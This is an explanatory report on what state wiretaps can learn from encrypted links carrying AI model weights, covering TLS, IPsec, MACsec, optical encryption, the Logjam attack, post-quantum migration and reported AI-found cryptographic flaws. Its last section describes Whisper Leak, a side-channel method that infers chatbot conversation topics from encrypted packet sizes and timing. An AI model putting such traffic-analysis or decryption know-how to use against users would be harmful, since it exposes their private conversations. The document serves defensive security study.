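An observer can calculate the size of the transfer by subtracting 17 bytes from each record's length and adding up the results. The one-terabyte file takes 61,035,156 full records and a last one of 4,096 bytes. The total would be slightly higher than the file's size because the transfer program adds some data of its own. It is harder to calculate if the program splits the file across several connections.

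TLS lets a program pad its records, but a padded record can't exceed the normal maximum size, and only the last of the 61 million records has room for padding. To hide the file's size, the program would have to send extra records containing only padding, which TLS permits but leaves to the application. Rescorla warns that traffic analysis is particularly easy when there are few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video service that has a fixed catalog. A developer with a handful of models of different sizes might be in a similar position.

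TLS doesn't encrypt or authenticate the headers outside its records, so anyone tapping the cable can still read the servers' IP addresses, the port numbers and the byte count.

Before sending data, the two programs agree on keys in an exchange called a handshake. The client's first message normally names the server it wants, because one internet address may host many websites. TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, which also contains the server's name, but not this first message, so an eavesdropper can usually still read the name.

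Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name that a client sends when it opens a TLS connection. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specified it as a standard in March. The client writes two opening messages. It encrypts the inner message, which contains the true server name, with a public key that the service provider publishes, usually through DNS, the internet's directory of names. The outer message is readable, carries the encrypted inner message, and gives only a general name for the provider. Someone tapping the cable can see that a client contacted the provider, but not which of its customers' sites the client wanted.

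How well Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides a site's name depends on how many sites share the provider's settings, a group Rescorla and colleagues call the anonymity set. A small business behind a large provider may share its set with thousands of others. An AI company that serves only its own site from its own addresses gets little from ECH, since the address already identifies it. The client's DNS query can also reveal the site's name unless the client encrypts that too.

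ECH is also vulnerable to a state that records traffic and later steals the provider's ECH key. The provider uses the same key for many connections until it replaces it, so the state can read the server names in every opening message it recorded during that period, though not the data that followed.

For the engineer's transfer, ECH makes little difference. The developer owns both servers and can give them meaningless names.

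Only the programs at the two ends, or front-end servers acting for them, as at Google in 2013, have the TLS keys; the carrier has none. TLS 1.3 normally creates fresh keys for each connection, so stealing a server's long-term private key doesn't unlock old recordings, although a weakness in the key exchange itself could. AES-GCM can safely encrypt only about 24 million full records under one key, and the July specification requires changing keys before that limit. Sending the one-terabyte file over a single connection would take three keys. But TLS computes each new key from the previous secret, so someone who steals the working secret of an open connection can compute all the later ones until there is a fresh handshake. A program that copies data between sites is therefore safer reconnecting regularly than holding one connection open for weeks.

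### IPsec: a packet inside another packet

IPsec usually runs on a gateway at the edge of each site. The server sends its twelve packets to the gateway, which encrypts each one, including its headers, and puts it inside a new packet addressed to the gateway at the other site. This is called tunnel mode. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) specifies the format and is still the standard.

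The new packet starts with a readable internet header that contains the two gateways' addresses and the number 50, which marks the packet as ESP. Three more readable fields follow: a four-byte label that identifies the key the receiving gateway should use, a four-byte sequence number, and the starting value the cipher needs. The encrypted part holds the original packet, some padding, and a code for the original packet's type. A check value at the end authenticates everything except the outer internet header.

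With AES-GCM, the additions come to 56 bytes per packet here. The tap records eleven packets of 1,496 bytes and one of 1,080, and an observer who knows the format can subtract the 56 bytes to get the original sizes. The observer can't tell which server or program sent the piece. If backups, user traffic and weights share a tunnel, they reach the tap as one flow between the same two addresses, and the observer can try to separate them only by size and timing.

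The sequence number is more revealing than it looks. It starts at 1 when the gateways agree on a new key and rises by one with each packet. Suppose an agency that samples links briefly, as GCHQ did, records an IPsec link for one second at 9:00 and again at 9:05, and finds that the counter has risen by 714 million. If most of the sampled packets are full:

714 million × 1,400 bytes ≈ 1 terabyte

The agency would know that about a terabyte had crossed the link, even though it had recorded almost none of it. This method fails if the gateways change keys between the samples, because the counter restarts. The visible counter also reaches its limit after 4.3 billion packets, which takes about nine minutes on a full 100-gigabit link. Kent recommends a 64-bit counter for fast links, but each packet carries only the lower 32 bits.

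*Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, an August 2026 draft by Klassert, Antony and Hopps, is a possible successor that would expose more. It puts the entire 64-bit counter in the packet. It also adds a readable session number, which can separate the streams inside one tunnel, and an option to leave part of the original packet's headers unencrypted so that network equipment can sort the traffic. These features help operators spread a heavy load over many processors, but they would also help a tap count each stream separately. The draft wouldn't replace the 2005 standard, so operators could keep using the old format.

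The gateways hold the IPsec keys. If the developer owns both gateways, the carrier can forward the packets but can't read their contents. A carrier that sells a "managed VPN" may run the gateways itself, and then it has the keys and receives the original packets unencrypted.

### MACsec: protection for one hop

MACsec works on Ethernet frames, one level below internet packets. It leaves the frame's destination and source hardware addresses readable and inserts a security tag after them. Seaman (2011), in *MACsec Test Vectors*, sets out the fields byte by byte:

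- a two-byte code that identifies the frame as MACsec
- one byte of flags, including the number of the key in use
- one byte that gives the exact length of very short frames and is zero for longer ones
- a four-byte packet number, which rises with each frame
- optionally, eight bytes that identify the sender

The frame's original contents come next, followed by a 16-byte check value. When encryption is on, MACsec encrypts the contents and authenticates them together with the addresses and the tag, according to a test document from IEEE 802.1, the group that maintains the standard. The contents include the whole internet packet, so someone tapping the link can't read the servers' internet addresses, only the hardware addresses of the two devices on the link. Those usually reveal little beyond the manufacturer.

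MACsec adds 32 bytes to each frame if the tag includes the optional sender field. The piece becomes eleven frames of 1,486 bytes and one of 1,070.

| Protocol | Readable, not authenticated | Readable but authenticated | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Ethernet, internet and TCP headers | Record type, version and length | Weights, true record type, padding |
| IPsec, tunnel mode | Ethernet header, outer internet header | Key label, sequence number, cipher starting value | Entire original packet, padding |
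| MACsec | VLAN tags, in some products | Hardware addresses, security tag | Entire original packet |

Frame sizes and timing are still visible. Between frames, an Ethernet line sends an idle pattern to keep the two ends synchronized. MACsec doesn't encrypt this pattern because the equipment generates it below the level where MACsec works. On the 100-gigabit link, the twelve frames take about 1.4 millionths of a second, then the idle pattern returns. A receiver on the tap can easily tell the frames from the idle pattern. In *MAC Privacy Protection Overview*, Fedyk and Seaman (2022) acknowledge that under standard encryption an observer can still use packet sizes, frequency and addresses to connect traffic with events. The amendment they were presenting, which the IEEE published in 2023, hides frames inside larger ones, but it reduces efficiency somewhat and adds some delay.

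MACsec and IPsec can both run in a mode that authenticates data without encrypting it. In several of Seaman's worked examples, the frame has a valid tag and check value but its contents are unencrypted. Kent requires every ESP product to offer an authentication-only mode. An operator told that a link runs MACsec therefore still has to check the settings to know whether the data are encrypted.

### Who decrypts a MACsec frame

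MACsec protects a frame from one device to the next. According to IEEE 802.1's *802.1AE*, the devices on a link authenticate one another and choose one of them as key server, which distributes the key that protects the frames. Each receiving device decrypts the frame. To forward the contents, it encrypts them again under the next link's key, or sends them unencrypted if that link has no MACsec.

A router has to decrypt MACsec traffic because it forwards packets by their internet addresses, which MACsec encrypts. If the developer's MACsec link ends at the carrier's router, the weights are readable inside that router for as long as it takes to forward them. The host state can order the carrier to copy them there, even if a splitter on the fiber on either side would produce only ciphertext.

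A carrier's switch doesn't always need to decrypt MACsec traffic, because it can forward Ethernet frames by their hardware addresses, which MACsec leaves readable. In Seaman's *MACsec hops*, a single protected hop can cross several switches in a provider's network if they only forward the frames. The customer's own devices then hold the keys at both ends. The main practical difficulty, according to Juniper, which makes such equipment, is that the devices agree on keys with a type of message that a switch normally processes itself instead of forwarding. The carrier's network must therefore let those messages through.

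In this pass-through arrangement, the carrier still sees the hardware addresses and the size and timing of each frame. It may also see VLAN tags, short labels that divide one physical network into several virtual ones. IEEE 802.1's *MACsec Enhanced* (2026) notes that some products leave these tags readable and unauthenticated so that switches can use them. Even if a tag is only a number, an observer can use it to separate training traffic from user traffic when the operator gives each its own number.

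Dark fiber is simpler because the developer connects its own MACsec device to each end, with no one else's switches in between. The carrier's amplifiers strengthen the light without decoding it. A tap on the fiber still records every frame, but no one along the route has the key.

A developer that buys an Ethernet service should therefore ask which machine is at the other end of the MACsec connection. The carrier can read the data if that machine is a box in the carrier's exchange a few kilometers away, but not if it is the developer's own device overseas.

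### Optical-layer encryption: hiding the volume

The equipment that sends light into a long-distance fiber transmits fixed-size frames back to back at a fixed rate. OTU4, a common format for 100-gigabit lines, uses frames of 16,320 bytes and starts a new one every 1.17 microseconds, or about 856,000 times a second. The frames carry data from the developer's router, or the router's idle pattern when it has no data to send.

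Without encryption, an observer can decode the frames and tell data from idle. Optical-layer encryption scrambles the whole payload, including the idle pattern, so data and idle both look like random bits. The twelve Ethernet frames that hold the piece fill a little more than one OTU4 frame. Later OTU4 frames might contain more weights or only idle, and the tap's record would look the same either way. The observer also can't see the 80-second burst from a one-terabyte transfer, because the line sends just as many bits in the 80 seconds before it.

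This needs no extra capacity, because the sender has already paid for the whole channel and the equipment would have sent the filler anyway. Kent says IPsec gateways could imitate the effect by sending dummy packets to keep the total traffic rate constant. The result would be "analogous to what a link crypto would offer at layer 1 or 2", meaning encryption at the optical or Ethernet level. Kent considers this impractical in many cases, because the dummy packets use up capacity that other traffic could share.

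Some information still gets through:

- The equipment leaves marker and monitoring bytes readable so that the receiver can find the start of each frame and count errors. They include a 64-byte label, in which an operator may have entered the names of the two sites.
- The line's speed sets an upper limit on the volume. A 100-gigabit line can't carry more than 1.08 petabytes a day.
- A carrier can see when a customer lights another wavelength or orders another fiber. That doesn't show what the customer sent on any particular day, but it does show that the customer expects to send more.

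The operator can fill the label with meaningless text, but would find it much harder to conceal the line's growth over months.

The encryption provides its full benefit only if it covers the stream all the way to the developer's equipment at the other end. On dark fiber, the developer can attach its own encrypting terminals. On a leased wavelength, it needs a carrier that will accept a finished optical-transport stream and carry it unchanged. Many leased circuits accept only Ethernet. The developer can send MACsec frames through these circuits, but the carrier's equipment can distinguish the frames from the idle pattern, so their sizes and the gaps between them are visible again. The encrypted stream must also pass unchanged through the landing station if another company's terminal equipment connects the land line to the undersea cable there.

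### When the carrier runs the encryption

Carriers also sell optical encryption as a service, installing and operating an encrypting terminal at each end of the link. The developer's router sends ordinary Ethernet frames through a short cable to the terminal, which encrypts them before transmission.

The state that controls the carrier then has at least three ways to get around the encryption. It can order the carrier to copy the frames as they enter the terminal. It can demand the keys and decrypt a recording made at the landing station. To learn only the traffic volume, it may need just the terminal's maintenance records, because such equipment commonly counts the frames and bytes passing through each port. Using those records would defeat the main reason for choosing optical encryption without requiring a fiber tap.

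Giving the developer control of the keys solves only part of this problem. Some terminals let a customer load keys that the carrier's staff can't read. The state then can't use the carrier to decrypt a recording, but the frames still enter the carrier's machine unencrypted, and the machine can still count the bytes. This was part of Anthropic's concern in its FCC filing.

Carrier-run encryption is still useful against other states. If an Emirati carrier encrypts a wavelength from Abu Dhabi to Marseille and the cable crosses Egypt, Egypt gets a constant stream of unreadable bits. The UAE can order its carrier to provide the contents, and France can do the same if a French company owns the far terminal. A customer worried mainly about transit countries might reasonably accept carrier-run encryption, but it does little for a customer worried about the host country.

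If the developer has already encrypted the weights file with TLS, the carrier's terminal receives only TLS records. The weights stay secret even if the carrier hands over every key it has, although the carrier can still measure the file's size.

### All four layers on one route

Suppose the developer has dark fiber on land, a fiber pair of its own in the undersea cable, and its own terminals at both ends. It can then use all four layers at once:

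1. The engineer's program encrypts the piece with TLS. The keys exist only on the sending server and the storage server at home.
2. A gateway in the developer's locked cage puts each packet into an IPsec tunnel to the home site.
3. The developer's router protects the resulting frames with MACsec. The device at the other end of that protected hop is the developer's router at home.
4. An encrypting terminal in the same cage puts the MACsec frames into a constant optical stream. The matching terminal overseas removes only this layer and passes the frames to the home router.

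The piece grows at each step. TLS turns 16,384 bytes into 16,406, which still fit into twelve packets. After IPsec and MACsec, the tap-side Ethernet frames are 1,542 bytes long, except for the last, which is 1,146. Ethernet also needs 24 bytes around each frame for synchronization, error checking and the minimum gap:

11 × (1,542 + 24) + (1,146 + 24) = 18,396 bytes

Without encryption, the same piece would take 17,320 bytes on the line, so the first three layers add about 6%. With them, the one-terabyte file takes about 90 seconds to send instead of 85. Larger packets would reduce the overhead to around 1%. Optical encryption adds nothing to the transfer time, because the optical frames are sent whether or not they are encrypted.

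What a state learns depends on where it taps this route:

| Place of the tap | What is readable there |
|---|---|
| Cable between the server and the gateway | Both servers' addresses, record lengths, timing |
| Cable between the router and the optical terminal | Two hardware addresses, frame sizes, gaps |
| Street fiber, landing station or undersea cable | A constant stream between two known places |
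| Backup route over an ordinary internet connection | Both gateways' addresses, packet sizes, packet counts, timing |

The cable between the router and the terminal can be exposed even if it is only a few meters long. If the router is in the developer's cage and the terminal is in the landlord's carrier room, the landlord can put a splitter on the cable and see every gap in the traffic that the optical layer was supposed to hide.

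The backup route is the main reason to keep IPsec in a design that already has MACsec. If a ship's anchor cuts the cable, the developer may have to send its traffic through a carrier's internet service for weeks. Optical encryption and the MACsec link to the home router can't protect the traffic on that route, because the carrier's routers have to read internet addresses. The IPsec tunnel still works there and hides the weights and the servers' addresses, but the traffic volume becomes visible on the day of the failure. A state that controls the cables could cause such a failure on purpose, though the developer might become suspicious.

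Using several layers also limits the damage from one stolen key or one hacked machine. A state that broke into the optical terminal would find MACsec frames and could measure the traffic. If it also had the router's keys, it would find IPsec packets, and if it had the gateway's keys too, it would find TLS records between named servers. It would still need access to one of the two servers to read the weights. Layering limits the damage only if the layers don't share keys or administrators. If one account can log in to the router, the gateway and the terminal, a single stolen password could open all three.

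Half of this equipment, including one end of every encrypted connection, is on the host state's territory, and no protocol prevents the police from entering the cage that holds it. But the developer would be much more likely to notice that than to notice someone copying the light from a cable at a landing station.

### What each protection hides

The table assumes a tap on the long-distance line, encryption switched on, no padding, and keys that only the two ends hold. The two rows about carriers show what a cooperating carrier can see if the developer hasn't already encrypted the data at a higher layer.

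| Protection | Content | Endpoints | Packet sizes | Timing | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Hidden | Server addresses visible; server name visible without ECH | Visible, with record lengths | Visible | Visible |
| IPsec in tunnel mode | Hidden | Only the gateways visible | Visible | Visible | Visible, sometimes from brief samples |
| MACsec between the customer's own devices | Hidden | Only the two devices' hardware addresses visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
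| MACsec ending at the carrier's router | Carrier can read it | Visible to the carrier | Visible to the carrier | Visible to the carrier | Visible to the carrier |
| Optical encryption run by the customer | Hidden | Only the two ends of the line visible | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, up to the line's capacity |
| Optical encryption run by the carrier | Carrier can read it | Visible to the carrier | Visible to the carrier | Visible to the carrier | Visible to the carrier |

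## Logjam: how recorded encrypted traffic can be read later

Encryption protects copied traffic only as long as the state can't work out the key. The two ends of a connection usually agree on that key through Diffie-Hellman key exchange, over the same line the state may be tapping. In 2015 researchers showed that much of the internet was using this method in a way that a well-funded government could probably break. A state that did so could read traffic it had stored years earlier. The researchers named their best-known attack Logjam.

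### Agreeing on a key in public

Both ends start from two public numbers, a prime and a base. The primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, but the steps are the same with a prime of 23 and a base of 5. "Mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The server in the overseas data center picks a secret number, 6, and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
2. The storage server at home picks its own secret number, 13, and sends 5¹³ mod 23 = 21.
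3. The first server raises the number it received to its own secret power: 21⁶ mod 23 = 18.
4. The storage server does the same: 8¹³ mod 23 = 18.

Both now have 18, because each has calculated the remainder when 5 to the power 6 × 13 is divided by 23, and they derive the encryption key from it. A tap records 23, 5, 8 and 21, but never 6, 13 or 18. To get the key, a listener must find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Mathematicians call the exponent a discrete logarithm. Finding it here takes at most 22 attempts, but with a prime of 309 digits (1024 bits) nobody could try all the powers.

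A listener who expects to see the prime 23 again can write out all 22 powers of 5 once. Breaking each new exchange then takes a single lookup, whatever secret numbers the two ends picked.

### One prime for millions of servers

Nobody can write out the full list for a large prime, but the best known attack, the number field sieve, also does work that can be reused. Most of the computation goes into building a database that depends only on the prime. A much shorter final step then solves any exchange that used that prime. Cryptographers knew this, but the engineers who built network products apparently didn't, and many products came with the same few standard primes built in.

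Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues tested the idea in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) on 512-bit primes, a length left over from American export restrictions of the 1990s. Building the database took about a week for each of two primes. Breaking a connection then took a median of 70 seconds. Browsers never requested such short primes but would accept one from a server. The attacker therefore also had to alter the opening messages so that the server chose a short prime and the browser mistook it for an ordinary one. This alteration is the Logjam attack itself, and 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable to it.

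For a state that only copies traffic, the team's estimate for 1024-bit primes is more important, because servers were already using those primes and the attacker wouldn't have to alter any traffic. Building the database for one prime would take about 6 million core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for one year). Each connection after that would take about 30 core-days, roughly 73 million times less work.

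In 2015 the researchers estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2019 they had lowered their estimate to about $13 million for special-purpose chips that could process one prime a year. They warn that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten, and part of the reduction assumes that a chip design for a related problem would work as well here. But the United States, whose codebreaking budget for 2012 was $10.5 billion, and several other governments could have afforded even $130 million.

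The team scanned the internet in early 2015 to see how many servers a passive listener could then have attacked:

| Type of server | After breaking one 1024-bit prime | After breaking ten |
|---|---|---|
| Popular encrypted websites | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| IPsec VPNs, older handshake (IKEv1) | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| IPsec VPNs, newer handshake (IKEv2) | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| SSH, used for remote logins | 25.7% | 25.7% |

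The VPN and SSH servers shared one prime, and the most common prime for websites was different. Two databases, at about $26 million, would therefore have covered everything in the middle column. The percentages count servers, so they don't show how much traffic was exposed or whether large companies' links were better protected than average.

VPNs were probably the best targets. A tunnel between two offices may carry thousands of people's traffic under one key exchange, so 30 core-days could be enough to decrypt all of it until the gateways next changed keys. Decrypting a million separate web connections, each with its own key exchange, would take about 82,000 core-years.

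These figures are out of date. TLS 1.3 doesn't allow 1024-bit primes, and most connections now use a version of Diffie-Hellman based on elliptic curves, to which the number field sieve doesn't apply. But these changes don't protect traffic that a state copied in 2012, because the recording still contains the original key exchange.

### Whether the NSA did it

In December 2014, Der Spiegel published NSA documents from Edward Snowden on decrypting VPNs. The documents describe a collection system that passively taps encrypted traffic and sends the handshake and a small sample to the agency's codebreakers. Their system tries to recover the key using high-performance computers and CORALREEF, a database of known VPN passwords. If it succeeds, it sends the key back, and the collection system decrypts the traffic waiting in its buffer.

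Adrian and colleagues point out that this fits an attack on Diffie-Hellman well. Someone who could compute the logarithms would still need both sides of the handshake and, for many older VPNs, the password, which the gateways mix into the key. The documents list the two-sided handshake and the password as requirements. A stolen password wouldn't be enough by itself, because the key also depends on the Diffie-Hellman secret. The researchers find it most persuasive that the process seems to have worked on VPNs in general, without the NSA having to break into each one.

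The documents are good evidence that the NSA could decrypt some VPN traffic from a passive tap. That its computers did so by solving discrete logarithms is an inference, and the researchers don't claim to have settled it. There are other ways to get the same result:

- The NSA could have taken keys from the equipment. One document mentions a router "implant" that made decryption possible without the handshake. The researchers read this as a separate method, which is reasonable, since the main process required the handshake.
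- The equipment could have been producing predictable secrets. From 2006 to 2014 the US standards agency, NIST, recommended a random-number generator called Dual EC DRBG, whose output would be predictable to anyone who had chosen its constants in a certain way. Many cryptographers suspect that the NSA had. In 2015 Juniper found that someone had secretly altered its firewalls, which used this generator, in a way that could expose VPN traffic.

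The NSA may well have used all three. The difference matters to an operator because a longer prime defeats the mathematical attack but does not protect against a hacked router or a random-number generator that lets a listener guess the 6 and the 13.

### What forward secrecy protects

In older versions of TLS, the browser often made up a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term public key instead of using Diffie-Hellman. A state could record such traffic for five years, steal the matching private key once, and read all of it.

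Diffie-Hellman prevents this if both ends pick new secret numbers for each connection and delete them afterwards. The server's long-term key then only proves its identity, so a thief can't use it to decrypt old recordings. This property is called forward secrecy. However, anyone who learns to solve for the exponents can still decrypt a recording, because it contains the 8 and the 21.

Operators of MACsec links commonly load the same long-term key into the devices at both ends, and one device uses it to encrypt the session keys it sends to the other. This setup has no Diffie-Hellman exchange to break, but it also lacks forward secrecy. Someone who recorded the link and stole the long-term key years later could decrypt the session keys, and then the traffic. Replacing the long-term key often and destroying the old one limits how much traffic a single stolen key could expose.

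A state that wants to read traffic later must also store it for years, whereas Tempora's buffer held content for only a few days. At an assumed $20 per terabyte of disk, storing the engineer's file of weights would cost $20. A full 100-gigabit link carries 394 petabytes a year, which would cost about $7.9 million to store. A state could afford that for one important link but not for thousands, so it would want to keep only the interesting transfers. If the line had optical-layer encryption, the state couldn't pick those out and would have to store everything or guess which parts to keep.

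### How long American agencies may keep ciphertext

American limits on keeping intercepted communications make an exception for encrypted traffic. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015 generally bars agencies from keeping private communications for more than five years if they were collected without a court order or similar legal process and the collection was likely to include Americans' messages. The limit doesn't apply if a communication is "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning", or if the agency reasonably believes that everyone involved is foreign. The NSA's rules for Section 702 contain a similar exception. The 2009 version, which the Guardian published in 2013, let the agency keep encrypted messages for as long as they were useful for codebreaking.

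Such an exception made sense when encryption was a sign that someone had something unusual to hide. Almost everything that leaves a data center is now encrypted, so the exception, read literally, covers nearly all of it. Storage costs probably restrict the NSA more than the deadline does.

### Quantum computers and the replacement for Diffie-Hellman

A large enough quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms quickly, both on elliptic curves and with ordinary primes, but nobody has built one. In May 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that a machine with fewer than a million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could break 2048-bit RSA, another widely used method, in under a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated that it would take 20 million qubits. Breaking the elliptic curves in common use would probably take a smaller machine than breaking RSA.

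NSA (2026) said on December 2 that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available." The notice doesn't name the adversaries or describe a case.

The main replacement is ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand a quantum computer. One end creates a temporary public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret. To break it, a listener has to solve a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Most systems run ML-KEM alongside an elliptic-curve exchange and mix the two results into one key, so a listener has to break both.

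Adoption differs a good deal between protocols:

- **TLS:** About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. This doesn't include transfers between a company's own servers.
- **IPsec:** A 2023 standard lets gateways add further exchanges, such as ML-KEM, to the usual one. Both gateways have to support it, and companies often keep such equipment for many years.
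- **MACsec:** Two devices that share a random 256-bit key don't need ML-KEM, because quantum computers offer little help against ciphers with keys that long. If the devices get their key through a TLS login instead, the link is only as safe as that login's key exchange.

Deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant encryption are moving closer. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must be quantum-resistant from January 1, 2027, and that an executive order this year moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Google is aiming for 2029. Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). These are dates for finishing an upgrade, not predictions of when a quantum computer will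 arrive.

Key exchange is more urgent than signatures because a forged signature is useful only while a connection is being set up. Chrome's plan to stop trusting one type of elliptic-curve certificate key in March 2027 will therefore help against impostors but won't protect recorded traffic.

### What AI has found

Two sets of AI results from the past few weeks bear on how long the wait might be, and early reports confused them.

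On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from an internal version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on problems related to ML-KEM. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes ML-KEM efficient, and that its running time grows unusually slowly as the problem gets bigger. That advantage is of no practical use at the sizes people use. Martin reports that a review panel of 21 cryptographers calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and found no new method for ordinary computers. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether it could ever become practical, and advises organizations to keep adopting ML-KEM.

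The second discovery is more worrying for anyone whose traffic is already in an archive. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies say these weaknesses are separate from the lattice papers, to which Otto had linked the NSA's warning, and that they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also sees no immediate threat, but that its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

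The companies are withholding their methods and haven't named the algorithms. As BagheeraAltered notes, they also haven't disclosed what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) places the weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. If that is right and ordinary computers can exploit the weakness, a state might be able to read recordings protected only by elliptic-curve cryptography long before anyone builds a large quantum computer. Connections that also used ML-KEM would still be safe.

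Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Until then, a state tapping their links may be recording some traffic encrypted with the older methods, and the upgrade won't protect traffic the state has already copied.

### Which AI secrets outlast the wait

A recording is worth keeping if the secret in it will still be valuable when the state can read it. Nobody outside a few companies and agencies can say with much confidence how long that will take, so the entries below compare several possible waits, based on judgment rather than measurement.

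| Secret | Value after 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a leading model | Moderate | Low | Almost none |
| Training methods and code | High | Low to moderate | Low |
| Sensitive customer conversations | High | High | Often still high |
| Keys and passwords still in use | High | High | High |
| Keys and passwords since replaced | Depends on what else the state recorded | The same | The same |

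Developers often replace their best model within a year. A state that copied the engineer's file in 2026 and decrypted it in 2031 would probably get a worse model than it could download for free. The old weights might still help it find weaknesses shared by newer models from the same developer, or recover confidential text the model had memorized from its training data. Neither use seems to justify keeping a large archive of recorded traffic.

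Training methods probably stay valuable somewhat longer. A list of failed experiments could save a competitor months of work even after the model is out of date. But rivals tend to rediscover good ideas, and employees take them along when they change jobs, so five years is a long time for a training method to stay secret.

Customer data can stay sensitive for a lifetime. People discuss illnesses, lawsuits and crimes with chatbots, and officials may paste in drafts of government papers. A state could use a student's conversation from 2026 to blackmail them if they had become a minister by 2041. Conversations also take up little space. At 10 kilobytes each, 100 million of them would take up as much as the one-terabyte weights file.

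Keys and passwords are harder to classify, because the developer can make them useless by replacing them, but a replaced key may still decrypt old recordings. Suppose an administrator sets the long-term MACsec key for an inter-site link during a remote SSH login, and the state records both the login and the link. If the state can break the login's key exchange in 2035, it gets the MACsec key and can decrypt everything it recorded on the link while that key was in use, even if the developer discarded the key years earlier.

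If recorded traffic can't be decrypted for a long time, administrators' logins and users' conversations need post-quantum key exchange more urgently than transfers of weights do. The weights become urgent too if the undisclosed weakness makes decryption practical within months, because the model would still be one of the best available.

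## Whisper Leak: what encrypted chatbot traffic gives away

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces of a chatbot's answer can reveal what the user asked about. The method works on a single user's connection, which the user's national carrier can see. It would probably fail on a busy link between two data centers, where thousands of users' answers travel mixed together.

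### Why a streamed answer leaks

A chatbot's language model generates its answer one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading at once. Each piece normally travels in its own TLS record, so an observer can work out its length.

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this on the web chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, where the fixed part of each packet was 102 bytes. DeepSeek's model splits the word "severability" into "sever" and "ability". The two packets would be 107 and 109 bytes long, and an observer who subtracted 102 from each would learn that a five-letter token came before a seven-letter one.

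The timing also depends on the text. Many services speed up their models by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses together, so predictable text comes out in bursts and less predictable text comes out more slowly.

In 2024 researchers at Ben-Gurion University reconstructed chatbots' answers from token lengths by using a language model to look for sentences that fit. They told Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, and it changed its service to prevent this. Several providers now pad their traffic or group tokens together, which according to *SkillWatermark* (2026) has made the 2024 method ineffective. Whisper Leak is designed only to recognize the topic, but it can work even when a provider groups tokens.

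### The experiment

McDonald and Bar Or assumed an observer who records encrypted traffic but can't alter or decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. They tested 28 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it a no-no to launder money?", then asked each chatbot each version 100 times. For background, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They also inserted extra spaces at random to make each query unique, so that providers couldn't save time by reusing earlier work.

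For each answer, the researchers recorded the sizes of the TLS records and the time gaps between them. They trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish answers about money laundering from the rest: a set of decision trees (LightGBM), a neural network for sequences (an LSTM), and a version of the language model BERT that processed sizes and times as if they were words. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question kept out of the training data.

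Recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. The main score averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing would score a little under 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone.

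### One conversation in 10,000

The test contained about as many money-laundering answers as background answers, but in real traffic very few conversations are about any given topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a population with 10,000 background conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% when the classifier caught 20% of the money-laundering conversations. For eight models, it was still 100% when the classifier caught half of them.

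Those perfect figures depend on a small test. The projections imply that each test used about 2,343 background questions, a fifth of the total, and "100%" means that the classifier wrongly flagged none of them. A single mistake changes the result completely. Suppose a state watches 10 million ordinary conversations and 1,000 about money laundering, and its classifier catches half of the 1,000 but also flags one ordinary conversation in 2,343:

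10,000,000 ÷ 2,343 ≈ 4,268 false alarms

500 ÷ (500 + 4,268) ≈ 10.5% precision

That is exactly the figure the researchers report for four of the models at 50% recall, including OpenAI's o1-mini. With no mistakes in 2,343 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 780, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test can't distinguish between the cases in this table:

| True rate of false alarms | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
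|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 780 | 500 | 12,821 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 2,343 | 500 | 4,268 | 10.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
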